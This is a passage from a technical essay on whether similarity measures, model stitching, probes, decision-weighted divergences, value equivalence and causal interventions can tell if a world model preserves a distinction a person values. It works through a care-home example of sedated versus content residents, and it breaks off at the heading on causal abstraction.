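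In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks that each generate a single image. What each neuron computes can also be drawn as an image, so people can compare the networks' internals by eye. Networks from an open-ended evolutionary search and networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, produced the same picture, but their neurons differed dramatically in ways the output images did not reveal. The gradient-trained networks had a disorganised structure that Kumar and colleagues call fractured and entangled.

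### High similarity without the valued distinction

Comparing representations directly avoids relying on outputs, but a high similarity score can still hide the merging of two states. Suppose a network describes each care-home resident with two uncorrelated numbers. The first is room temperature, scaled to have a variance of 1. The second is 1 if the resident is sedated and 0 if she is content. If 1% of residents are sedated, the second number has a variance of about 0.01.

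A second network keeps the temperature and deletes the other number. Dividing by the number of inputs turns the entries in the CKA formula into variances and covariances, so

CKA = 1² / (√(1² + 0.01²) × 1) = 0.99995.

A third network does the reverse, keeping sedation and deleting temperature.

| Compared with the original | Linear CKA | Average canonical correlation | Sedated residents a probe can find |
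|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 0.99995 | 0.5 | none |
| Sedation only | 0.01 | 0.5 | all |

The network that has lost everything this person values is nearly identical to the original under CKA, while the network that has kept all of it is almost unrelated to the original. Mutual information ranked the two coarse partitions the same way, but CKA exaggerates the gap because it squares the variances.

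The score also depends on the scale of each number and on how many residents are sedated. If the original network used 10 for a sedated resident instead of 1, the information would be the same, but deleting that number would lower CKA to 0.71. If the network used 1 and half the residents were sedated, CKA after the deletion would be 0.97.

CCA does better here because it gives each direction equal weight and counts a missing direction as a correlation of zero. This advantage shrinks in a large network. If a representation loses one of its 768 independent directions, the average canonical correlation is still 0.9987.

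Ding and colleagues tested the measures on BERT, a 2018 language model whose standard version has 768 neurons in each layer. They split the last layer's representation into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance, and deleted them one at a time, starting with the one with the least variance. They then used a linear probe to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They judged whether a change in similarity was large enough to notice by comparing it with the usual difference between networks trained from different random starts.

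| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeds this baseline | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe started at 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and had lost more than half of that advantage by the time CKA exceeded the baseline. Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation, responded much earlier.

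But this version of CCA also gives false alarms. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in random initialization than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. A measure this sensitive to harmless differences can't easily show whether a valued distinction has been lost.

Ding and colleagues propose testing a similarity measure against something it is supposed to predict, such as a probe's accuracy. The tester collects many representations and checks whether larger distances from a reference representation go with larger changes in that accuracy, or in whatever other function she has chosen. Across their benchmarks, which contained 30,480 examples, the Procrustes distance performed consistently well. But on one set, which concerned how networks handle unfamiliar data, no measure did significantly better than chance.

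If the chosen function is a probe for sedation, the tester already has a direct test of the distinction, and the general measure is useful mainly for networks she can't probe.

### Averages over many possible readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains why the worked example gives such an extreme result. Suppose someone wants to read a target, meaning one number for each input, from each of two networks. For each network, she finds the weighted sum of activations that best fits the target, subject to a penalty. She then measures how well the two readouts match by multiplying them together. Linear CKA is the average match over random targets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

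The penalty determines how much each direction counts. CKA penalizes large weights. A direction with little variance needs large weights to produce a strong signal, so it adds little to the average. CCA penalizes the strength of the signal instead, so a direction's variance doesn't affect how much it counts.

The targets in this average have values that are uncorrelated from one input to the next, like a list of random numbers. The distinction a person values is a single target. If that target is sedation, the best readout from the network that kept only temperature is zero for every resident, so the match is zero. The match for temperature is perfect and dominates the average.

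Harvey and colleagues also define a worst case, the target for which the two readouts match least. A high worst-case score would guarantee that the readouts match well on every distinction, but such a score is rarely possible. When there are more inputs than neurons, there are some targets that neither readout can capture at all, so the worst-case score can't be above zero even if the networks are identical.

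They suggest that future work could use fixed sets of targets suited to a particular context. For the care home, someone could label examples for sedation, pain and loneliness, and compare the networks only on those labels. As with the information bottleneck, someone has to choose the targets and label enough examples.

### Stitching unrelated networks together

Stitching seems to come closer to testing how a representation is used, because the second network has to perform its task using the first network's representation. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that stitching can succeed even when the two networks represent very different information.

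Smith and colleagues' main experiments used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In one dataset the colour always matched the digit, so every 0 was on red and every 1 on green. They trained one network to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds and another to recognise colours behind random digits. They then stitched the colour network to the digit network using images where colour and digit matched. At every layer they tried, the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone.

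This result might have occurred because information about the digit's shape passed through the colour network, even though that network doesn't need it. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain coloured squares and stitched it to one trained on greyscale digits. They trained and tested the connection only on coloured squares, so no image contained a digit. The greyscale network had an accuracy of 99.0% on its own task, and the combined network scored 100% on the squares.

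Smith and colleagues could stitch even random noise to a digit network without loss of accuracy. They chose ten random vectors, one for each digit, and added more noise to make thousands of examples. They report similar results for more realistic data, including a network trained on photographs and another trained on birdsong.

This is possible because the connecting layer only has to learn which of ten clusters on one side goes with which of ten on the other, whatever the clusters originally meant. Suppose a care home gives blue wristbands to sedated residents. A network that recognises the wristbands could then be fully compatible with one that recognises sedation, until the home changed its wristbands.

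A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, since the training may have missed a good connection. The coloured-square and noise experiments depart from the usual procedure by giving the stitched network a different task from the one its second half originally learned. Smith and colleagues made this change to rule out leaked information. But the usual procedure still has the wristband problem whenever two features go together in the data.

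The result depends on how the connection is trained. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes task loss matching, which trains the connection to make the final output correct, from direct matching, which trains it to reproduce the second network's representation. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that task loss matching can rate other layers as more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself. This can happen when the connection produces representations unlike any the second network normally has. Direct matching avoided this problem.

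However, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can be too strict because it ignores which parts of the representation the later layers use. The paper proposes training the stitched network to imitate the second network's internal processing from the join onwards. An abstract of the same work attributes the failures that Smith and colleagues found to ignoring each network's invariances, the input changes that leave its response unchanged.

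Direct matching can also give a high score to a network that has lost a distinction a particular person values. If the connection minimises average squared error, the care-home network that lost the sedation distinction can still reproduce about 99% of the original's variance. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that the similarity between two networks' tables of input similarities, the quantity behind CKA, can limit the error after stitching. This result is useful for the task that defines the error, but it gives little information about whether the networks share a distinction the task doesn't need.

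### Distinctions that are present but unused

A probe tests for a named distinction directly, so it avoids much of this trouble. A successful probe shows that the distinction is present in the representation, but not that the network uses it. Shape information could pass through a colour network that doesn't use it, as in the first stitching experiment, and a probe for shape might then succeed. Harvey and colleagues likewise say that what a linear readout can recover may be an imperfect proxy for what a system does.

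If a person only needs to translate the network's states into her own, it is enough that a probe can find the distinction, since she can build the translation map from the probe and apply her own utility function to the result. If the network itself chooses care plans, she also needs to know that changing its representation from "content" to "sedated" would change its choice. To find out, she has to intervene on the representation and observe what happens.

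A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the network may have lost the distinction or may encode it in a way that a weighted sum can't recover. When few residents are sedated, overall accuracy is a poor guide, so the tester should use equal numbers of content and sedated residents or report how many of the sedated residents the probe finds.

### Do capable models converge?

Some researchers expect these problems to shrink as models improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even when their architectures, tasks and types of data differ. The proposed reason is that images, text and other data are all projections of one underlying reality, so good models of any of them approach the same structure.

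The evidence for convergence comes largely from comparing nearest neighbours. For each input, researchers list the other inputs that each of two networks represents most similarly, then count how many appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap was greater among more capable models, including between vision and language models. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Huh's team found only limited convergence with standard linear measures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

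Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, questioned how much of the trend is real. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes their argument that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, as can comparisons that combine scores from many pairs of layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 such pairs, so chance may account for much of the best score. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the data to break any real correspondence. After they corrected for it, the trends in CKA, the Procrustes distance and a version of CCA largely disappeared. Agreement on which inputs are neighbours still increased with scale, but agreement on the distances between those neighbours did not.

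Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the maximum over layers may have removed the trend in CKA. They consider convergence of the whole representation an open question. They also point out that the hypothesis claims a very strong kind of agreement, while neighbour overlap is evidence for a much weaker kind.

Much of the similarity may come from the models' shared architecture rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Models with random, untrained parameters had a CKA of 0.864, while trained models had only 0.612. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. These figures concern CKA, so they don't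 rule out growing agreement about neighbours.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on others. It also warns that almost any two representations will pass a sufficiently permissive comparison on a small sample. For example, with 100 inputs and 768 neurons, a linear map can usually match any two representations perfectly.

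*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a philosophical version of this criticism. Similar activation patterns may reflect spurious correlations, and researchers need to study how the whole system uses a representation in a task to decide what it is about. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) sets out to test whether models that predict the effects of actions converge, a question it describes as largely unexplored. Most existing evidence is about images and text.

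### Convergence and a single valued distinction

Even if convergence is real, two models could match on almost every pair of neighbours and still differ completely on sedation. Suppose we have records of 10,000 residents, 100 of them sedated, and list each resident's ten nearest neighbours in both models. One model places the sedated residents in their own cluster. The other scatters them at random among the content residents but is otherwise identical.

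For a content resident, about 99% of the neighbours match, because on average one in every hundred neighbours in the second model is sedated. For a sedated resident, almost none match. The average overlap is about 98%, even though the second model has merged the two conditions. A researcher who saw the overlap rise from 50% to 98% as models grew would have good evidence that the models were converging, but couldn't tell from it whether they distinguished sedated residents from content ones.

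Convergence is more likely to preserve distinctions that affect many tasks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* lists training on a broader set of tasks as one factor that may make representations more similar. If a model has to predict how residents walk, eat, talk and sleep, separating sedated residents from content ones helps with several of those predictions. Each behavior gives evidence of whether a resident is sedated, much as the redundancy condition for natural latents requires. A distinction that affects only a few people, in ways that the data hardly record, is much less likely to be preserved.

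Models can also converge on a representation that merges different conditions. If they all learn from records in which nobody noted sedation, and a sedated resident looks like a sleepy one, the best predictor of those records may not distinguish the two. Better training would then make the models more alike without making any of them more useful to this person. Even if ten such models agreed almost perfectly, she would still need to probe at least one of them with examples of residents whose condition she knew.

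## Weighting differences by what they do to utility

None of the similarity scores discussed so far includes a utility function. The most direct fix is to add one, so that a difference between two models counts only if it changes how good a plan is or what someone should do.

Several such measures share one form. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two models give to the outcomes of a plan, and let C be a class of utility functions. The distance between the models is the largest gap in expected utility that any function in the class produces:

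distance = max over u in C of |E_P(u) − E_Q(u)|.

Statisticians call this an integral probability metric. *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences That Affect Decision Making* (Zhao, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes these metrics as one of the two main families of measures in machine learning, alongside the family that includes KL divergence. The distance is total variation if C contains every function with values between 0 and 1, and it is the error in one person's expected utility if C contains only her U.

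Suppose a first model predicts that a new care plan will leave 1% of residents sedated and half the rooms warm. A second model differs from the first only in predicting that 90% of the rooms will be warm. A third, as in the earlier example, differs from the first only in predicting that 11% of residents will be sedated. In all three models, whether a resident is sedated is independent of whether their room is warm.

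| Functions in the class (values from 0 to 1) | First and second model | First and third model |
|---|---|---|
| All functions of condition and temperature | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Functions of temperature only | 0.4 | 0 |
| Functions of condition only | 0 | 0.1 |
| Functions of one sensor reading | 0 | 0.01 |

The total variation in the first row is four times as large between the first and second models as between the first and third. But a person who cares only about contentment would find the second model perfect and worry about the third. As before, the sensor predictions in the last row show only a tenth of the difference in contentment.

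Few similarity measures account for the purpose of a comparison. In *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2023) compared 118 methods and found that most cannot make meaningful use of a target variable.

### The error left by the best translation

The distance above requires both models to describe the same outcomes. The statistician Lucien Le Cam developed a measure for sources that report in different terms. It quantifies how well someone who sees one source's reports could imitate the other's.

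A person sees a report from source X and converts it, possibly at random, into one of source Y's reports. For each state, her error is the total variation distance between the distribution of her converted reports and the distribution of Y's real reports. The deficiency of X relative to Y is the largest error across states, under the conversion that makes this largest error as small as possible. The conversion acts as a translation map φ, so the deficiency measures the error that remains under the best φ.

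*Complementary Information Sources* (2026) shows that if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the deficiency equals the most anyone can lose by using X in place of Y. *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) gives the same kind of guarantee for every decision with a bounded loss. A deficiency of zero means that X can reproduce Y perfectly, which is the condition in Blackwell's theorem.

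In the care home, suppose someone sees only model A's report ("warm" or "cool") and has to imitate a report of the resident's condition. Their best strategy is to say "content" half the time, which gives an error of 0.5 for every resident. This matches the earlier result that any single value for a merged state is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. The rarity of sedation makes no difference because the deficiency depends on the worst state, not an average. The deficiency therefore reflects rare distinctions that barely affect KL divergence and mutual information.

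The deficiency also measures how far one sensor falls short of another, whereas Blackwell's order is all-or-nothing. The care home's new motion sensor did not rank above the old one, but its deficiency relative to the old one is only 0.0006. Even the unusual person who was better off with the old sensor loses less than 0.02% of the range of her payoffs from the change. A manager could reasonably buy the new sensor. She should keep count of such replacements, though, because *Complementary Information Sources* points out that the errors add up along a chain of comparisons. After a hundred of them, the deficiency would be guaranteed only to be at most 0.06.

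The deficiency covers such a wide class of decisions that it does not show which distinction matters. The report of a resident's condition has a deficiency of 0.5 relative to model A's temperature report, and the deficiency in the other direction is also 0.5. Narrower versions exist, such as the one that *A quantum version of randomization criterion* (2010) defines for decisions with at most a given number of options. To help this person, though, the class has to reflect what the decision is about, because a limit on the number of options treats a yes-or-no decision about heating the same as one about sedation.

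### Differences that change a decision

Zhao and colleagues build a measure around a single decision. Someone must choose an action a before learning the outcome x, and then suffers a loss ℓ(x, a). The H-entropy of a distribution p is the smallest expected loss she can achieve:

H(p) = min over a of E_p[ℓ(x, a)].

If the action is to announce a probability forecast and the loss is log-loss, H is ordinary entropy. To compare p with q, Zhao and colleagues mix them half and half and calculate how much harder the decision becomes. The simplest version of their H-divergence is

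D(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2.

Let p and q be distributions over a resident's condition and the next sensor reading, where p describes a resident known to be content and q describes one known to be sedated. The utility-weighted difference between p and q depends entirely on the decision being made.

| Decision | Best loss if content | Best loss if sedated | Best loss for the mixture | H-divergence |
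|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the next reading (1 if wrong) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Visit or not (1 if wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Still" is a best guess for both residents, so someone who guesses readings gains nothing from knowing which resident she has. But the right choice about visiting differs, because the nurse should visit sedated residents and leave content ones in peace. If a needless visit reduced utility by only 0.1, the nurse could visit everyone and lose 0.05 on average, and the divergence would fall to 0.05. The measure therefore reflects how much utility the nurse would lose by confusing the two residents, given the options available.

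Zhao and colleagues state that the divergence is above zero exactly when p and q have no best action in common. This holds for the version above, but it does not seem to hold for every version their general definition covers. One version subtracts the smaller of the two entropies instead of their average, and it gives 0.05 for the guessing task even though "still" is a best guess for both residents.

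Changing the loss also changed which features the measure selected in real data. Zhao and colleagues used the measure to pick the five features most useful for predicting income in a standard dataset. Education, capital gains and sex were among the five whichever loss they used. The other two were age and occupation under a neutral loss, relationship and marital status when errors about low earners counted for more, and age and race when errors about high earners counted for more.

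An older measure comes closer to value loss, the utility a person forgoes by deciding with the wrong model. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* defines the discrepancy between a distribution and an action as the extra expected loss from taking that action instead of the best one. To compare two models, one takes the action that is best under the second and calculates its discrepancy under the first. Suppose checking a resident carries a loss of 0.05 and missing a sedated one carries a loss of 1. If 11% are sedated but a model's estimate is 1%, its user will not check anyone, and her expected loss per resident will be 0.06 higher than necessary. If the estimate is 6%, she will check everyone, which is the best action, and have no extra loss. The error of five percentage points does not affect this decision, although it might affect others.

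The same idea measures the loss from merging states. *Ideal Abstractions for Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) looks for partitions that raise the H-entropy of a decision as little as possible. For the nurse's visits, merging warm with cool adds no expected loss, while merging content with sedated adds 0.01 if every mistake counts as 1. If missing a sedated resident is a hundred times as bad as a needless visit, the second merge adds 0.99. Entropy ranked these merges in the opposite order. *What Is the Right Notion of Distance Between Predict-Then-Optimize Tasks?* applies similar reasoning to whole datasets by including decision regret in the distance between them.

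### Value equivalence

World models usually serve a long series of decisions, in which each action affects later states. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines a comparison for this case based on the Bellman update, the basic step a planner uses to work out how good each state is.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose someone has a provisional value v(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. The Bellman update gives each present state s the value

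(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ × v(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the average runs over the policy's actions and the model's predictions of the next state. Repeating the update always leads to the true long-run value of the policy, whatever provisional values the planner started with.

For example, a content day might have a reward of 1 and a sedated day 0, with γ = 0.9. If staff carry on as usual, a content resident has a 0.1% chance of being sedated the next day, and a sedated resident has a 10% chance of being content. The values start at v = 1 for content and 0 for sedated. The first update changes them to 1 + 0.9 × 0.999 = 1.899 for content and 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for sedated. After many updates they settle at about 9.95 and 4.71.

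Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if, for each policy in Π and each function in V, both models give the same Bellman update at every state. Someone who plans only with those policies and functions can use either model, even if the models differ in every other way.

Each addition to Π or V rules out more models. The care home example has four situations and two actions, visiting and leaving alone, and the rewards are already known. A model gives the probabilities of the next situation for each of the eight combinations of situation and action. Each set of four probabilities has three free numbers, because the four add up to 1, so the model has 24 free numbers. Suppose Π contains two policies, "always visit" and "never visit".

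| Functions in V | What the model must predict correctly | Free numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 24 |
| Contentment | how often the resident will be content | 16 |
| Contentment and warmth | also how often the room will be warm | 8 |
| These two, and being both content and warm | also how often both will be true together | 0 |

Only the true model is left at the last step. Grimm and colleagues prove a general limit on how many numbers can stay free. The limit is 24, 16 and 8 for these three choices of V because it does not use the constraint that probabilities add up to 1. Grimm and colleagues also show that the number left free depends on both Π and V. If Π contained only "never visit", the 12 numbers that describe the effects of visiting would stay free however many functions V contained.

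Ordinary training by maximum likelihood, which minimises KL divergence from the data, can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. Grimm and colleagues compared it with training for value equivalence on small control tasks, including moving between four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the models' capacity and averaged results over 30 runs. In the four rooms and in a game of catching a falling object, the value-equivalent models produced better policies at every capacity tested, and the gap was widest for the most restricted models. A model that can't represent everything is more useful if it represents what affects value.

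A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), loosens the requirement. A model is proper value equivalent if it gives every policy in Π the correct long-run value, even if it gets single Bellman updates of other functions wrong. Even when Π contains all policies, many different models can qualify, and planning with any of them still yields the best policy. One such model of the four rooms contained many diagonal moves, which the real environment does not allow, but its errors cancelled exactly and every policy had its correct value.

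This guarantee needs a complete set of policies. Grimm and colleagues note that leaving out even one policy may lose the guarantee, if that policy is the only best one. Because no one can check every policy in a large environment, they instead added a sample of past policies to the training of MuZero, a system that learned chess, Go and Atari games with a model of this general kind. Over 57 Atari games and 500 million frames, the median score rose by a small but significant amount.

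### Trained models and limited capacity

*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) combines value equivalence with rate distortion theory. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and may lack the capacity to learn it fully, so it aims to learn a simplified environment that keeps as few bits about the real one as possible while keeping the expected distortion at or below a limit D. The distortion is the largest squared difference between the two environments' Bellman updates, across all states and the chosen policies and functions.

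They prove that simplifying the environment reduces reward by at most 2H√D per episode of H steps, as long as the sets include every deterministic policy and the value functions those policies generate. With ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and D = 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. The agent also loses reward while it learns the simplified environment, and their limit on that loss depends on an assumption they leave for future work.

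Their illustration is an environment with N separate parts, where the nth part can yield a reward of at most 1/n at each step. They suggest that an agent could learn the first few parts and ignore the rest as negligible. Each later part is negligible by itself, but their total may not be. With 10,000 parts, the first hundred can yield up to 5.2 at each step and the other 9,900 up to 4.6. The distortion depends on the total, so a small D would prevent the agent from ignoring all the later parts. It would not protect a person's minor concerns if she listed only her major ones.

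Recent work applies these ideas to larger systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents value-aware model learning, which trains a model to minimise its largest error in expected next-state value over a class of functions. Mistakes about a feature that no function in the class uses do not add to this error. According to the survey, world models that learn by reconstructing images violate this principle when the images contain a lot of detail unrelated to reward. *VPFlow* (2026) uses recorded data to train agents to reach goals, and requires only that a predicted state have the same value as the real one (that is, lie on the same level set of the value function).

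*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tested how accurate such valuations are in ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. The agent predicts what will follow each of two actions and prefers the one whose predicted outcome it values more. The comparison is correct if that action earned more. When the model predicted that one of the actions would end the episode, 95% of comparisons were correct. When it predicted that both would let the episode continue, the agent had to rely on its own estimates of value, and only 55% were correct, compared with 50% by chance. An added training signal, called the value channel, raised this to 62%. The estimates for unfinished episodes, where a person most needs the model, were therefore still weak.

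Weighting differences by utility cannot make up for situations missing from the data. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) studied world models written as computer programs. One program's predictions were within a billionth of the truth in every test case, yet a planner that used it earned almost none of the available reward, because the program lacked a rule that the test cases never triggered. The paper recommends changing what the test covers, because no reweighting of the loss can recover a rule from a sample that never triggered it. Likewise, if the care home's records contain no sedated residents, giving sedation more weight has no effect, however large the weight.

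### Where the utility function comes from

Weighting differences by utility seems circular, because it requires stating U in the other model's terms. Anyone who could already do that wouldn't need a measure to check whether U is preserved.

Grimm and colleagues also ask how anyone can know the right policies and functions in advance. Their answers draw on the structure of the problem and on which functions the agent can represent. These answers help a planner to plan, but they don't identify what a person values. In the experiments the environment supplies the reward, whereas no display in a care home shows how content a resident is.

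The best reply is that U only needs to be defined in the person's own model. She can treat the other model as a source of reports, collect cases in which she knows both the report and the resident's condition, and calculate how well she could decide using the reports. The rise in H-entropy is the result of this calculation. For model A, she finds that reports of "warm" and "cool" don't improve her visits at all, and she can find this without assigning a value to "warm" or "cool".

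She also doesn't need to know U exactly. If she can say only that temperature doesn't matter to her, the class shrinks to functions of condition, and the first table is enough to judge the three models correctly without her having to say how bad sedation is.

This reply works for testing a model, provided that someone finds out the condition of enough residents. It works less well for a planner that chooses actions independently, which needs a value for each of its own states. The test can show that no good values exist, but it cannot supply them.

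### How wide to make the class

A narrow class leaves out any value that nobody listed. If V contains only contentment, a model may have residents' friendships completely wrong and still pass. A wide class catches such errors by requiring the model to get nearly everything right. In the care home, three functions were enough to require the complete true model. Arumugam and Van Roy similarly prove that enlarging either set never reduces the number of bits a simplified model must keep.

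A short list of functions can cover many values. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that is value equivalent for some functions is also value equivalent for every weighted sum of them. A model that handles contentment and warmth correctly therefore serves a person who gives contentment three times the weight of warmth, and also a person who dislikes warm rooms and so gives warmth a negative weight.

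Suppose twenty yes-or-no features describe a resident's day.

| Values the model must serve | Functions needed in V |
|---|---|
| Any weighted sum of single features | 20 |
| Also any value that depends on a pair of features | 210 |
| Any value at all | 1,048,575 |

The middle row covers someone who wants a resident's room to be warm only when the resident is awake, and it requires a tiny fraction of the full list. A developer who doesn't know what users will care about could reasonably start with that row.

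But all three rows, like Blackwell's guarantee, cover only values that depend on the listed features. If nobody recorded whether residents are lonely, even the last row leaves loneliness out.

### The right number without the concept

Model A's states, "warm" and "cool", each cover content and sedated residents in a ratio of 99 to 1. A random φ can send each state to "content" with probability 0.99, and U∘φ then gives both states the value 0.99. This is the residents' average contentment, so the translation has no error on average. But nothing in model A corresponds to being content or being sedated. The value 0.99 would be equally correct for a home where nobody is sedated and everyone is slightly bored.

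Whether value equivalence exposes this depends on which list of states the tester uses. The table shows Bellman updates for the earlier example, in which a content day has a reward of 1 and staff carry on as usual.

| Present state | True update | Model A with the value 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 1.899 | 1.881 |
| Sedated | 0.09 | 1.881 |
| Warm room, condition unknown | 1.881 | 1.881 |
| Cool room, condition unknown | 1.881 | 1.881 |

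A tester who checks each of the person's states finds a large error for sedated residents, while one who checks each of model A's states finds none. Grimm and colleagues assume that both models share a given list of states, but acknowledge that an agent usually has to construct its own from observations. They also note that if an agent groups states into clusters, it can't distinguish two models with the same transition probabilities between clusters. Averaging over all residents also hides the problem, since the average size of model A's error is 0.036 overall but 1.79 for sedated residents.

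For one fixed utility function and a complete set of policies, a planner does not need the concept. If a model gives the correct value to every policy, the policy with the highest value in the model is the best one, as Grimm and colleagues prove for proper value equivalence. For example, a model with impossible diagonal moves still leads people to the right room.

People's values can change. Suppose the person learns that a few residents are sedated because they are dying and would otherwise be in pain, and she decides that sedating them is kind. In her own model, she can change the value of those cases and plan again. Model A has no separate value for them, so someone who can tell the residents apart would have to supply a new figure to replace 0.99. Arumugam and Van Roy describe an extreme case, in which an agent uses a distortion based only on the value of the best available behaviour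 and sets D to zero. Its simplified environment then keeps no information about the real one beyond what that value conveys.

A better answer is to put descriptions into V alongside utilities. One function could be 1 for a sedated resident and 0 for anyone else. To give correct updates for that function, a model has to predict sedation, whatever value anyone attaches to it. Enough functions and policies determine the whole model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), which tries to recover an agent's world model from its estimates of value, restates the conditions for this. The functions must be able to generate every possible function of the states, and there must be as many independent policies as actions.

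The descriptive function works only if the tester applies it to residents whose condition she knows. Otherwise model A can give each of its states a sedation score of 0.01, which is right on average, as 0.99 was. Both figures depend on sedation staying as common as it is now, which a care plan can change.

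## Comparing models under interventions

The care home's records describe what happens when staff carry on as usual. A care plan changes what staff do, so two models that fit the records equally well may predict different results for the plan. Comparing the models under interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside, can reveal such differences.

### Seeing and doing

The standard tool for this is a structural causal model, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The model has background variables, whose values come from outside it and follow a probability distribution, and internal variables. Each internal variable has a function that sets its value using the background variables and some of the other internal variables.

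For the care home, let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each resident.

- **Condition:** sedated if u₁ is below 0.01, otherwise content.
- **Room:** warm if u₂ is below 0.5, otherwise cool.
- **Reading:** "still" if u₃ is below 0.50 for a content resident or below 0.60 for a sedated one, otherwise "moving".

The intervention do(condition = sedated) replaces the first rule with the constant "sedated" and leaves the other two unchanged. Every resident is then sedated, and the sensor reads "still" 60% of the time.

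Setting a variable can have different consequences from observing it. If a nurse sees a reading of "still", the probability that the resident is sedated rises from 1% to 1.2%. If someone rigs the sensor so that it always reads "still", the probability stays at 1%, because the reading has no effect on the resident.

The difference can be large enough to reverse a decision. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually give a drug to patients with this symptom and not to others. The drug saves every resistant patient and kills everyone else who takes it.

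| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival under the doctors' usual practice | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if an official decides for everyone | 25% | 40% |

A model that predicted survival perfectly from these records would make the drug look beneficial, even though giving it to everyone would lower survival by 15 percentage points compared with giving it to no one.

Two causal models can also give the same probabilities for every observation but predict different results for an intervention. In another of their examples, half of all patients receive a treatment and half recover, and treatment and recovery are unrelated in the records. In the first model, one coin flip determines treatment and a separate one determines recovery. In the second model, each patient also has two coins, but patients receive the treatment if their coins match, and they recover if their first coin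 is heads. The treatment would also cure patients with tails and then heads, but their coins don't match, so they never get it. Both models give every combination of treatment and recovery a probability of one quarter. If everyone received the treatment, the first model predicts that half would recover, and the second predicts three-quarters.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model, there is another that gives the same probabilities to all observations but different probabilities under some intervention. Collecting more observational data therefore cannot distinguish the two models. This result is part of their causal hierarchy theorem, which also covers counterfactual questions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a description of constant length is enough to answer every observational question, but answering questions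 about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the model's size.

Despite the theorem, someone who already knows which variables affect which can often calculate the result of an intervention from records alone, and anyone who can run an experiment can measure it. But a small prediction error on past data does not by itself establish these causal relationships.

### Sedating every resident

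Model A has only two states, "warm" and "cool", and it matched the sensor perfectly for residents whose condition was unknown. Its translation map sent both states to "content" with probability 0.99, which was also right on average. For three policies, the table shows the total variation distance between the true distribution and the one produced by model A and its translation map.

| | Room temperature | One sensor reading | Condition |
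|---|---|---|---|
| Staff carry on as usual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff warm every room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff sedate every resident | 0 | 0.099 | 0.99 |

Warming the rooms reveals no error, because model A predicts temperature correctly. Sedating everyone reduces the true value to 0, but the translated value stays at 0.99, which is almost the largest error possible. The sensor predictions get worse by only 0.028 bits per reading, because the true probability of "still" is 0.60 and model A's is 0.501.

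Over a few hundred readings, even 0.028 bits per reading would add up to convincing evidence that something is wrong with model A. But a developer who looked only at the sensor could fix the wrong thing. She might add a rule that raises the probability of "still" to 0.60 whenever staff give everyone the sedative. The model would then predict single readings perfectly under all three policies, but its states would remain "warm" and "cool", and the translated value of sedating everyone would remain 0.99.

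Comparing models under interventions therefore helps only if the outcomes compared include the variable someone values. In the care home, someone has to check on the residents after the change and compare their condition with the translated prediction.

### Causal abstraction

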